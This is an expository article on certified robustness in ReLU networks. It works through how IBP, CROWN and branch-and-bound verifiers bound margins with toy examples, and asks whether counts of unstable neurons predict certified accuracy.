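# Predicting certified robustness in deep networks from neuron stability and variance

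## What is certified robustness, and what would it take to predict it?

Certified robustness is a mathematically proven guarantee that no change to a neural network's input within a stated limit will change its output by more than a stated amount. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery to two research groups working independently, one led by Biggio and the other by Szegedy. Random noise rarely causes these failures unless it is large, but a search algorithm finds them with little computation, so tests on noisy images give little information about the worst case. Many proposed defences seemed to work but later failed against stronger attacks.

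A proof establishes that a network is robust for the inputs and changes it covers, but finding one can take a lot of computation. For networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind in this field, the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities inside the network that are easier to compute and might predict which networks will have high certified robustness. Examples are how many neurons can switch on or off when the input changes, and how much the neurons' values vary. Nearly all the evidence on these quantities comes from small image networks, on datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs).

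### The robustness property

Take an input x and a perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of x against which the guarantee must hold. Most experiments use the set of images that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 2/255. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set.

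One exception anywhere in the set makes the property false.

Regression networks, which output numbers rather than labels, need a looser condition, because almost any change of input moves a number slightly. The property then allows a tolerance δ:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x′ in the perturbation set.

*Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for keypoint detection, where the network locates particular points in an image and δ is measured in pixels. Its perturbation set contains the images produced by shifting brightness or contrast by up to ε, so a single number describes each perturbation.

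Neither condition requires the prediction to be correct. If a classifier labels an image of a 7 as a 1, a certificate at that image proves only that the classifier will also label every allowed variant as a 1.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves will stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the robustness property of a given network at a given input. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses a similar measure for regression, counting a predicted angle as correct if it falls within 10° of the truth. At a perturbation radius of 0.15, its method reached 95% certified accuracy, while two rivals reached 2% and 39%. Nearly all certified predictions were accurate for all three methods, so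 the rivals scored lower because they certified fewer predictions.

An attack works from the other side: it searches the perturbation set for an input that changes the answer. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which the search fails. A failed search proves nothing, since a better attack might succeed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) accordingly treats results from AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks, as an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A verifier errs in the opposite direction, because it may return "unknown" for an input that is in fact robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) combines the two bounds:

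certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs occasionally meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found adversarial examples at ε = 0.1 for 4.38% of an MNIST classifier's test inputs and proved the rest robust, so its robust accuracy on that test set is exactly 95.62%.

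The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can also be almost total. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used adversarial training, which fits a network to perturbed inputs found by an attack and involves no proof. Their MNIST network kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.1, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten inputs robust within 1,000 seconds, and they list its certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten inputs is a small sample, though all five of their adversarially trained networks had the same result. They trained a second network of the same architecture on a loss that included computed bounds on the worst case, and it scored 98.55% under attack and 98.53% certified.

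In the same paper's CIFAR-10 comparison at ε = 2/255, an older training method, CC-DIST, had higher accuracy under attack than the new method (69.97% vs. 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% vs. 65.20%). So a quantity that correctly ranks networks by their resistance to attacks may still rank them incorrectly by what a verifier can prove.

The lower bound also assumes that the verifier makes no errors, but computers round their arithmetic, and rounding can invalidate a proof. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark built around floating-point errors on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

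### Inside a ReLU network

A ReLU network turns an input into scores by repeating two steps. Write h₀ = x. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights Wᵢ and adds a vector of biases bᵢ:

zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ.

Each entry of zᵢ is the pre-activation of one neuron. The ReLU activation function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ). The final layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Convolutional layers fit this description because a convolution is multiplication by a sparse matrix with repeated entries.

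Everything in the network except the ReLUs is linear. If every neuron kept its on/off state throughout the perturbation set, the network would be a linear map plus a constant on that set, and proving robustness would be easy. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, which may be on for some perturbations and off for others.

The margin is the highest class score minus the second highest. A correctly classified input x is robust exactly when the true class scores higher than every other class throughout the perturbation set. This depends on how large the margin is at x and how fast the true class's lead can shrink as the input changes.

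The Lipschitz constant measures the second of these. It is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer, with ordinary Euclidean distance, this factor is the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of the weight matrix. For example, the matrix W₁ with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to lengths 3 and about 1.97, and leaves (0, 1) at length 1. It stretches no unit vector beyond length 3, so its spectral norm is 3.

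Now we add a ReLU, which never magnifies a distance, and a second layer W₂ with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), whose spectral norm is 2. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound of 3 × 2 = 6 for the whole network. The true constant is only 3, because the two layers stretch different directions. Brau and colleagues note that the product is typically far too pessimistic in trained networks also.

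A known Lipschitz constant L certifies that no Euclidean perturbation shorter than margin / (√2 · L) can change the label. With zero biases, the toy network gives the input (1, 0.5) scores of 3 and 1, so the margin is 2. The certified radius is 0.47 with L = 3 and 0.24 with the product bound of 6. The nearest input where the label changes is 0.55 away.

### What a predictor might track

The figure of 0.55 describes the network itself, while 0.47 and 0.24 also depend on the method of proof. A predictor of certified accuracy could be tracking a property of the network alone, how well the proof method works on it, or how long the proof takes.

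*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds networks that are robust by design and shows that verifiers can still fail to prove them robust. One construction pairs two neurons that receive the same signal s but have different biases. Suppose s ranges from −1 to 1 and the biases are 0.5 and 0. The first neuron's output is never less than the second's, so the first output minus the second is never negative. A method that bounds each neuron separately finds only that the first output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1, so it must allow for a difference as low as −1. If the correct class leads by this difference plus 0.5, its lead is always at least 0.5, but the method can guarantee only that the lead is at least −0.5, so it cannot prove that the correct class always wins.

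Certified accuracy depends on the time limit as well as on the network and the verifier. A complete verifier settles every case if it can run long enough, but Tjeng and colleagues point out that with a time limit it leaves some cases undecided, as an incomplete verifier does. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives a worst-case running time that grows as 2^U, where U is the number of unstable neurons. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the 900-second limit. Limits also differ between papers, with Le and Cao allowing 300 seconds per input and Tjeng and colleagues allowing 1,200.

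If removing a tenth of a network's neurons raises certified accuracy by five points, the smaller network may be more robust. It may also be no more robust but easier to bound, or the verifier may finish in time more often. Accuracy under attack helps distinguish these explanations. If it stays the same while certified accuracy rises, the gain probably comes from easier verification rather than greater robustness. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) usefully reports standard accuracy, accuracy under attack, certified accuracy, the share of unstable neurons and verification time separately.

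### What it means to say that a measure predicts

Hu and colleagues write that certifiable robustness "can be indicated by" their neuron measure. This could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the measure correlates with certified accuracy across networks, that changing the measure changes certified accuracy, or that the measure can replace the verifier.

Showing a **correlation** requires many networks that differ in architecture, training method and perturbation size, and a measure that ranks them in roughly the order of their certified accuracy. The measure has to be compared with certified accuracy itself. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a near-linear inverse relationship between a network's effective dimensionality and its adversarial robustness, but the CIFAR-10 reversal above shows why such a result need not hold for certified robustness. The comparison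 also has to be between networks. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) compares local smoothness with the certified radius input by input, which helps identify images that are easier to certify but doesn't directly show which network to choose.

An average correlation can also hide failures, as research on generalization (how well a network does on data it has not seen) has shown. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) tested 40 measures on a large collection of networks and warned that some pick up spurious correlations. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found no measure that predicted the direction of change better than a coin flip in every experimental setting. Measures for certification may fare better, but a correlation from one architecture on one dataset is weak evidence.

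**Intervention.** Networks with few unstable neurons might certify well only because a third factor, such as smaller weights, causes both. To rule that out, an experimenter has to change the number of unstable neurons deliberately while holding the architecture, data, perturbation set, verifier and time limit fixed, and has to train several networks for each condition. This is difficult because a new training penalty alters weights throughout the network, which also changes the margin and the Lipschitz constant. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a partial remedy from the generalization literature. It checks whether a measure still carries information about the outcome after conditioning on up to two training settings, and keeps the lowest score. This rules out some rival explanations, but not all of them.

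*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) proposes that larger perturbations and closely spaced classes create more unstable neurons, which in turn make certified training (training on computed worst-case bounds) fall behind adversarial training. The ablations vary the perturbations and the data but not the neuron count directly, so they don't establish that unstable neurons cause the gap. They also measure error on clean and attacked inputs, not certified accuracy.

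A measure can replace the verifier only if a theorem proves that a good value guarantees robustness at the input in question. Testing more networks cannot establish that guarantee. The margin divided by √2 · L meets this requirement. The CLEVER score, which uses extreme value statistics to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, does not. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the score reflects the level of robustness in different networks but say "it is not a certified lower bound". Such a score can still help decide which of fifty candidate networks to verify first, because that requires only a dependable correlation.

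### Two words with double meanings

"Stable" can mean that a neuron keeps the same on/off state over the whole perturbation set, which is how Tjeng and colleagues use it, or that its value changes little. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) measures the change in value as the average distance between a neuron's outputs on clean and adversarial inputs. A neuron can be stable in one sense but not the other. If its pre-activation ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, its value hardly changes, but its state can switch because the range crosses zero. If the pre-activation ranges from 5 to 50, the neuron stays on even though its value changes a lot. From here on, "stable" and "unstable" refer only to the on/off state.

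"Variance" is just as ambiguous. Perturbation variance is the variance of a neuron's pre-activation over random perturbations of a single input, with the network held fixed. Seed variance, the subject of Le and Cao's paper, is the spread of a result across networks that differ only in their training seed. We can't infer anything about either one from a low value of the other.

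## How do certification methods compute a guarantee?

A certification method computes a lower bound on the true class's lead over the other classes across the whole perturbation set. If the bound is above zero, the network is robust at that input. Otherwise the method has proved nothing, because the bound may be too loose.

Verifiers mainly compute bounds using interval bound propagation (IBP), linear relaxation, or branch and bound. Apart from rounding errors, a positive bound from any of them is a valid proof. Only branch and bound is complete, meaning that it decides every case given enough time. IBP and linear relaxation finish quickly, but extra time doesn't help when they fail to find a proof.

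A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, and each may move by at most 0.5, so x₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [0.3, 1.3]. The two pre-activations and the margin f (here the true class's score minus the other class's) are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

f = relu(z₁) − relu(z₂).

The subscripts on z refer to neurons here, not layers. With no perturbation, f = 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. The lowest value of f in the perturbation set is 0.6, which occurs whenever x₂ = 0.3. So the network is robust at this input, but not every method can prove it.

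### Interval bound propagation

IBP encloses each layer's possible values in a box, with one independent interval for each neuron. It stores the box as a vector of centres μ and a vector of radii r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The signs drop out of the second formula because each input can move in whichever direction pushes the neuron further. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

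In the example, the input box has centre (1, 0.8) and radius (0.5, 0.5). The first layer gives centres of 1.8 and 0.2, and both radii are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. So z₁ lies in [0.8, 2.8] and z₂ in [−0.8, 1.2]. The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to [0, 1.2]. Subtracting the largest second output from the smallest first output gives f ≥ 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. This bound is negative, so it does not prove that f stays positive.

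Both pre-activation intervals are exact, so the bound becomes loose only when the last layer combines them. z₁ = 0.8 requires x₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 1.2 requires x₁ = 1.5, so no single input produces both values, but the separate intervals don't capture this constraint.

IBP is sometimes exact. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, give the example y = 2 − relu(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. IBP computes the exact range of y, [0, 2], because the network has only one neuron, so no two neurons need different inputs to reach their bounds. IBP is much looser in deep networks, and Mao and colleagues cite work in which its error grows exponentially with depth.

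### Linear relaxation

Zhang and colleagues' CROWN method expresses each bound as a linear function of the network's inputs, so when an input raises one neuron and lowers another, its contributions can cancel.

Stable neurons need no approximation, since a ReLU that is always on returns its pre-activation and one that is always off returns zero. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

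relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The lower line is az, where a can be any number from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

In the example z₁ is always positive, so its ReLU is exact. The neuron z₂ is unstable, with l = −0.8 and u = 1.2, and its upper line is 0.6z₂ + 0.48. Because f subtracts relu(z₂), a lower bound on f needs this upper line:

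f ≥ z₁ − (0.6z₂ + 0.48) = 0.4x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 0.48.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.2, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. This is above zero, so CROWN proves that the network is robust.

The bound is still 0.4 below the true minimum, entirely because one unstable ReLU was replaced with a line. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, z₂ is 0.2, so the ReLU outputs 0.2, but the upper line gives 0.6.

For deeper networks, CROWN works backwards from the output. To compute a lower bound, it replaces each neuron in a layer with the neuron's lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if its coefficient is negative. It then multiplies by the layer's weights to get coefficients for the previous layer, and continues until only the inputs remain. If every input can move by at most ε, the minimum of the resulting linear function is its value at the unperturbed input minus ε times the sum of the coefficients'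 absolute values. In this example, the minimum is 1.2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, as before.

Zhang and colleagues note that bounding the difference between two class scores directly improves on bounding each score separately. If the two ReLU outputs in the example were the class scores, bounding them separately with CROWN would show that the first is at least 0.8 and the second at most 1.2. The lower bound on their difference would again be −0.4, which is too low to prove that the first score is always higher.

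The lines also depend on l and u, so CROWN has to bound every earlier layer before it can bound the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows polynomially, as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN can handle a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while Reluplex, an early complete verifier, can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

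A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes a that give the best final bound. It wouldn't help in the example, because the calculation doesn't use the lower line of z₂. Removing the remaining error requires handling the on and off states separately.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an unstable neuron into its two cases and bounds each one. In the example only z₂ needs splitting.

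If z₂ is negative or zero, its ReLU outputs zero. Then f = z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.8.

If z₂ is positive, its ReLU returns z₂. Then f = z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, which is at least 0.6.

The lower of the two results is 0.6, the true minimum.

The bound of 0.8 in the first case is loose because it ignores the condition that defines the case, z₂ ≤ 0. Under that condition, x₁ ≤ x₂, and the lowest possible f is 1.0 (at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5). The β-CROWN method includes such conditions in the bound by adding a multiple of the split neuron. Since z₂ is never positive in this case, f ≥ z₁ + βz₂ for any β ≥ 0. Choosing β = 1 gives f ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1.0, the exact minimum. The tighter bound makes no difference here, but in larger networks many combinations of on and off states never occur, and they can't be ruled out without these conditions.

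With many unstable neurons, the verifier splits one, bounds both branches, and drops any branch whose bound is above zero. It splits the remaining branches again on other neurons. The search ends when no branches remain or when the verifier finds a real counterexample. If it splits every unstable neuron in a branch, the network is linear there and linear programming solves that branch exactly. The method is therefore complete, but it can be slow because each split can double the number of branches.

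The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with this search. According to its developers' description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it optimises the slopes by gradient ascent, adds the split conditions through β-CROWN, and runs the bound calculations on graphics processors. It also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller networks it can switch to mixed integer programming, the approach of Tjeng and colleagues.

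The example also shows how the methods compare as the perturbation grows. The formulas in the table hold for ε between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Method | Lower bound on f | Bound at ε = 0.5 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.6 − 4ε | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| CROWN | 1.7 − 3ε | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Branch and bound | 1.6 − 2ε | 0.6 | 0.80 |

When ε is below 0.1, z₂ stays positive and the network has no unstable neurons. CROWN's bound is then exact, at 1.6 − 2ε, but IBP still gives 1.6 − 4ε. So IBP can be loose even when every neuron is stable. In this example, counting unstable neurons would show when CROWN's bound becomes loose, but it would not reveal IBP's error, which is 2ε whether or not z₂ is unstable.

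Unstable neurons can also make a proof harder without changing what the network computes. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but the same outputs. Its developers use it to turn old verification problems into harder ones.

### Why exact verification is NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for solving a problem already known to be NP-hard. For ReLU networks, a convenient choice of known problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C".

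We can build a ReLU network with one hidden layer that encodes any such list. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for true. The clause above becomes the neuron

relu(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) = relu(B − A − C).

When each input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neuron outputs over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

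Inputs such as 0.5 don't correspond to true or false, so the network also has to detect them. For an input x, the expression relu(x) − 2relu(x − 0.5) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The second output sums this expression over all the inputs. The clauses have a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes the first output at least 1 and the second output at most 0.

The network needs only one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, so a verifier that quickly decided every network of this kind would also quickly decide every 3-SAT problem. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do that. The competition that Ladner and colleagues report includes 100 networks built this way. The organisers know whether each formula has a solution, so they can use the networks to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

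NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a network trained on images may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle, and training can make it even easier.

### Training a network to be certifiable

Ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the true class has a small or negative lead. Certified training computes this loss from a verifier's lower bounds on the leads instead of the actual leads. The loss on a training image is then low only if the verifier can show that the true class stays ahead.

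Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made this work on a larger scale with IBP, which is cheap enough to run at every training step. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the loss as

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the IBP bounds).

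The weight κ falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises gradually to its target. In the original version, this schedule could take hundreds of passes through the data, because applying the full perturbation too early made training unstable.

With two classes, the usual loss for a margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the worked example, this is 0.18 at the unperturbed margin of 1.6, 0.44 at the true worst case of 0.6, and 0.91 at the IBP bound of −0.4. Training on the IBP loss would therefore favor large changes to a network that is already robust.

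Training with the IBP loss discourages weights that cancel across layers. If all neurons are on, two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ act as the single matrix W₂W₁, and the true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|r. IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. In the example, x₁ cancels out of W₂W₁ but still adds 2ε to the IBP radius. Training can reduce the loss by shrinking the weights or by avoiding such cancellations, even though cancellation does not harm robustness. The result is over-regularisation, where the loss rules out functions that would have been robust and fitted the data well.

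Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give quite weak bounds for general networks, but Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained with IBP adapt until the bounds are tight.

IBP training greatly lowers ordinary accuracy. When Mao and colleagues trained one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, standard training reached 91.27% accuracy on unperturbed images, while IBP training reached 67.49% for ε = 2/255 and 48.51% for ε = 8/255. Robustness itself is probably not the main reason for the drop, because at ε = 8/255 an adversarially trained network had almost the same accuracy under attack as the IBP network (35.93% vs. 35.48%) but classified 78.71% of unperturbed images correctly. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the two networks may not be equally robust, but a 30-point gap is hard to explain without the looseness of the bounds.

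Tighter bounds look like the obvious remedy, but training with them often gives worse results, for reasons that have to do with how smoothly the loss changes. Newer methods keep IBP and reduce its influence by mixing in attacks:

- **SABR** runs an attack to find a bad point in the perturbation set, then applies IBP to a small box around it. Suppose an attack on the worked example finds the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.3, and the small box has a tenth of the original radius. Moved just far enough to lie inside the perturbation set, the box has its centre at (1, 0.35), and IBP gives a margin of at least 0.5. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.6 than −0.4 is.
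- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the loss at the attack point and the full IBP loss. With a weight of 0.1 on IBP, the example's loss is 0.49, close to the true worst-case loss of 0.44.
- **TAPS** applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

In Mao and colleagues' comparison at ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP raised both ordinary accuracy, to 78.82%, and certified accuracy. But none of these losses is a valid bound on the worst case. A low SABR loss doesn't guarantee robustness in the parts of the perturbation set outside the small box, so the guarantee must come from a verifier run after training. Training with these losses also does less to tighten the network's IBP bounds, which makes a complete verifier more important.

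Designers choose the weight on the IBP term, which sets a network's trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned each method across the whole trade-off and found that no method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Two networks can therefore differ in certified accuracy because their designers chose different trade-offs, which complicates testing a predictor on published networks.

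### What verifiers can handle now

The main public test of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 edition and one withdrew. The tasks came from 25 benchmarks, each with a total time limit of six hours. Verifiers gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Le and Cao point out that it solved most of its cases within five minutes and few more after that.

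In 2026 it won again and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. That share is high, but the entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the track, and the people who propose benchmarks choose the time limits. The results give a rough idea of how much the compute-intensive parts of a verifier contribute. An entry called SuperSimple ran an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branching. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks had already removed the cases that basic CROWN can prove.

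The networks in the 2026 competition vary enormously in size, as these examples from Ladner and colleagues show.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4 thousand | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13 thousand | 5 | 116 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
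| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

The last row is less impressive than it seems. The size of the perturbation set matters as much as the size of the network, and some of the properties in that row allow only a single pixel to change.

A new benchmark of six networks trained with MTL-IBP is closer to the experiments on neuron stability and variance. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. The timeouts were not spread evenly across the networks. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of images undecided, while a wider version had 60.28% with 14.33% undecided. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network and from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wider one. The standard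 network is easier to certify, but we can't tell which is more robust.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are still hard to verify even when they are tiny. The two vision transformers in the table have two and three layers, and their designers replaced standard layer normalisation with a version that is easier to verify. Much of the difficulty comes from attention, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Attention multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, then converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. Linear relaxation has to replace the multiplication with straight-line bounds, which loses precision.

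*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the possible values with polynomials, which can keep the multiplication exact. Its method also uses the fact that the weights sum to one. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The third is at least 0.2, so the first two sum to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and so at least 0.2 below the first. The separate ranges would allow both to be 0.5. On the first layer of a small test model, the method certified on average about 28 percentage points more cases than CROWN.

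The method has been applied to models ranging from 1,218 parameters to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million. Many of the certificates concern which word an attention head weights most heavily, not the model's final answer. The perturbations move the numbers that represent a word by only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so no certificate covers swapping one word for another.

Results for more than one layer need more caution. The method replaces the layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. In practice, this allowance is the sampled error multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, but sampling can miss the worst case, so these certificates are weaker than the proofs that α,β-CROWN produces for small image networks. A proven allowance exists, but it is much looser. Even with the sampled allowance,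 the method certified only 41.1% of cases on GPT-2 medium, compared with an upper bound of 90.9% from attacks. Each case took about 45 minutes.

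## Do networks with fewer unstable neurons certify better?

Networks trained for certification usually have far fewer unstable neurons than other networks. Among networks trained for certification, however, those with fewer unstable neurons don't reliably have higher certified accuracy, and in some comparisons the network with more unstable neurons does better. Both findings come from experiments from 2021 to 2023 on small image classifiers.

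### Active, inactive and unstable neurons

The pre-activation bounds l and u put a ReLU neuron in one of three states:

- **Active** (l ≥ 0): always on.
- **Inactive** (u ≤ 0): always off. Some papers call these neurons dead.
- **Unstable** (l < 0 < u): possibly on or off, as far as the bounds show.

A neuron can be active for one image and unstable for the next, so researchers usually average the number of unstable neurons over many test inputs. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* divides the number of unstable neurons by the total number of neurons. This share is easier to compare between networks of different sizes than a raw count, but it doesn't show how many unstable neurons a verifier has to handle. A share of five per cent means 50 unstable neurons in a network of 1,000 and 5,000 in a network of 100,000.

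The count of unstable neurons also depends on which verifier computes the bounds. Suppose the margin f from the earlier two-neuron example were the input to a third ReLU. At ε = 0.5, IBP bounds f between −0.4 and 2.8, so the third neuron counts as unstable. CROWN's lower bound on f is 0.2, so the same neuron counts as active. The true minimum of f is 0.6, so the neuron is always active and IBP's count is one too high.

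A verifier's count of unstable neurons is an upper limit on the number that actually switch. If a neuron switches, its pre-activation is negative for some allowed inputs and positive for others. Any valid bounds must include both, so the verifier counts the neuron as unstable.

### The error at one unstable neuron

As *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the Lean proof assistant, notes, linear bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons. The size of the error follows from CROWN's upper line, u(z − l) / (u − l). When z is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so the error is the height of the line. It grows as z rises towards zero. When z is positive, the error is the height of the line minus z, which simplifies to |l|(u − z) / (u − l) and shrinks as z rises. The error is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

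u|l| / (u − l).

A neuron with l = −0.001 and u = 5 has a largest error of 5 × 0.001 / 5.001, or about 0.001. A neuron with l = −2.5 and u = 2.5 has a largest error of 6.25 / 5 = 1.25. Both intervals are about 5 wide and each neuron adds one to the count of unstable neurons, but the second error is about 1,250 times the first. The count therefore leaves out most of the information about how much precision the relaxation loses.

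The formula also equals the interval's width times s(1 − s), where s = u / (u − l) is the slope of the upper line. For a given width, the error is largest when s is ½ and falls towards zero as s approaches 0 (nearly inactive) or 1 (nearly active). *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting* includes a training penalty intended to push slopes away from ½.

Even a better verifier can't remove this error if it treats each neuron separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the convex hull of an unstable ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains its graph. The hull is a triangle whose upper edge is the line that CROWN uses.

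The sum of the neurons' errors depends on how the network's weights are scaled, unlike the count of unstable neurons. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function and the neuron's state doesn't change, but its error becomes ten times as large. A useful sum has to multiply each error by the weight that carries it towards the output.

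The choice of lower line also affects certified accuracy. CROWN's usual rule gives this line a slope of 1 when u is at least |l|, so it drops as low as l even though a ReLU never outputs less than zero. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect on an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 8/255, using IBP to bound the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final margin. Certified accuracy was 14.34% with the usual rule and 29.99% with a rule that kept every unstable neuron's lower line at zero. It roughly doubled even though the hidden bounds, and therefore the number of unstable neurons, were the same in both tests.

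### The number of cases to check

Branch and bound can remove the relaxation error, but it takes more time. Each split can double the number of cases, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. That is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than a billion for thirty.

Verifiers rarely need that many. They may never have to split a neuron like the one with l = −0.001, because its relaxation is already almost exact.

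The shape of the perturbation set also limits how many on/off combinations can occur. In Hu and colleagues' brightness perturbations, a single number describes the whole change. Each first-layer pre-activation is a linear function of that number and crosses zero at most once, so thirty unstable neurons in the first layer produce at most 31 combinations. When every pixel can change independently, the same number of unstable neurons can produce many more combinations, and verification can take much more work.

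### Counts under different training methods

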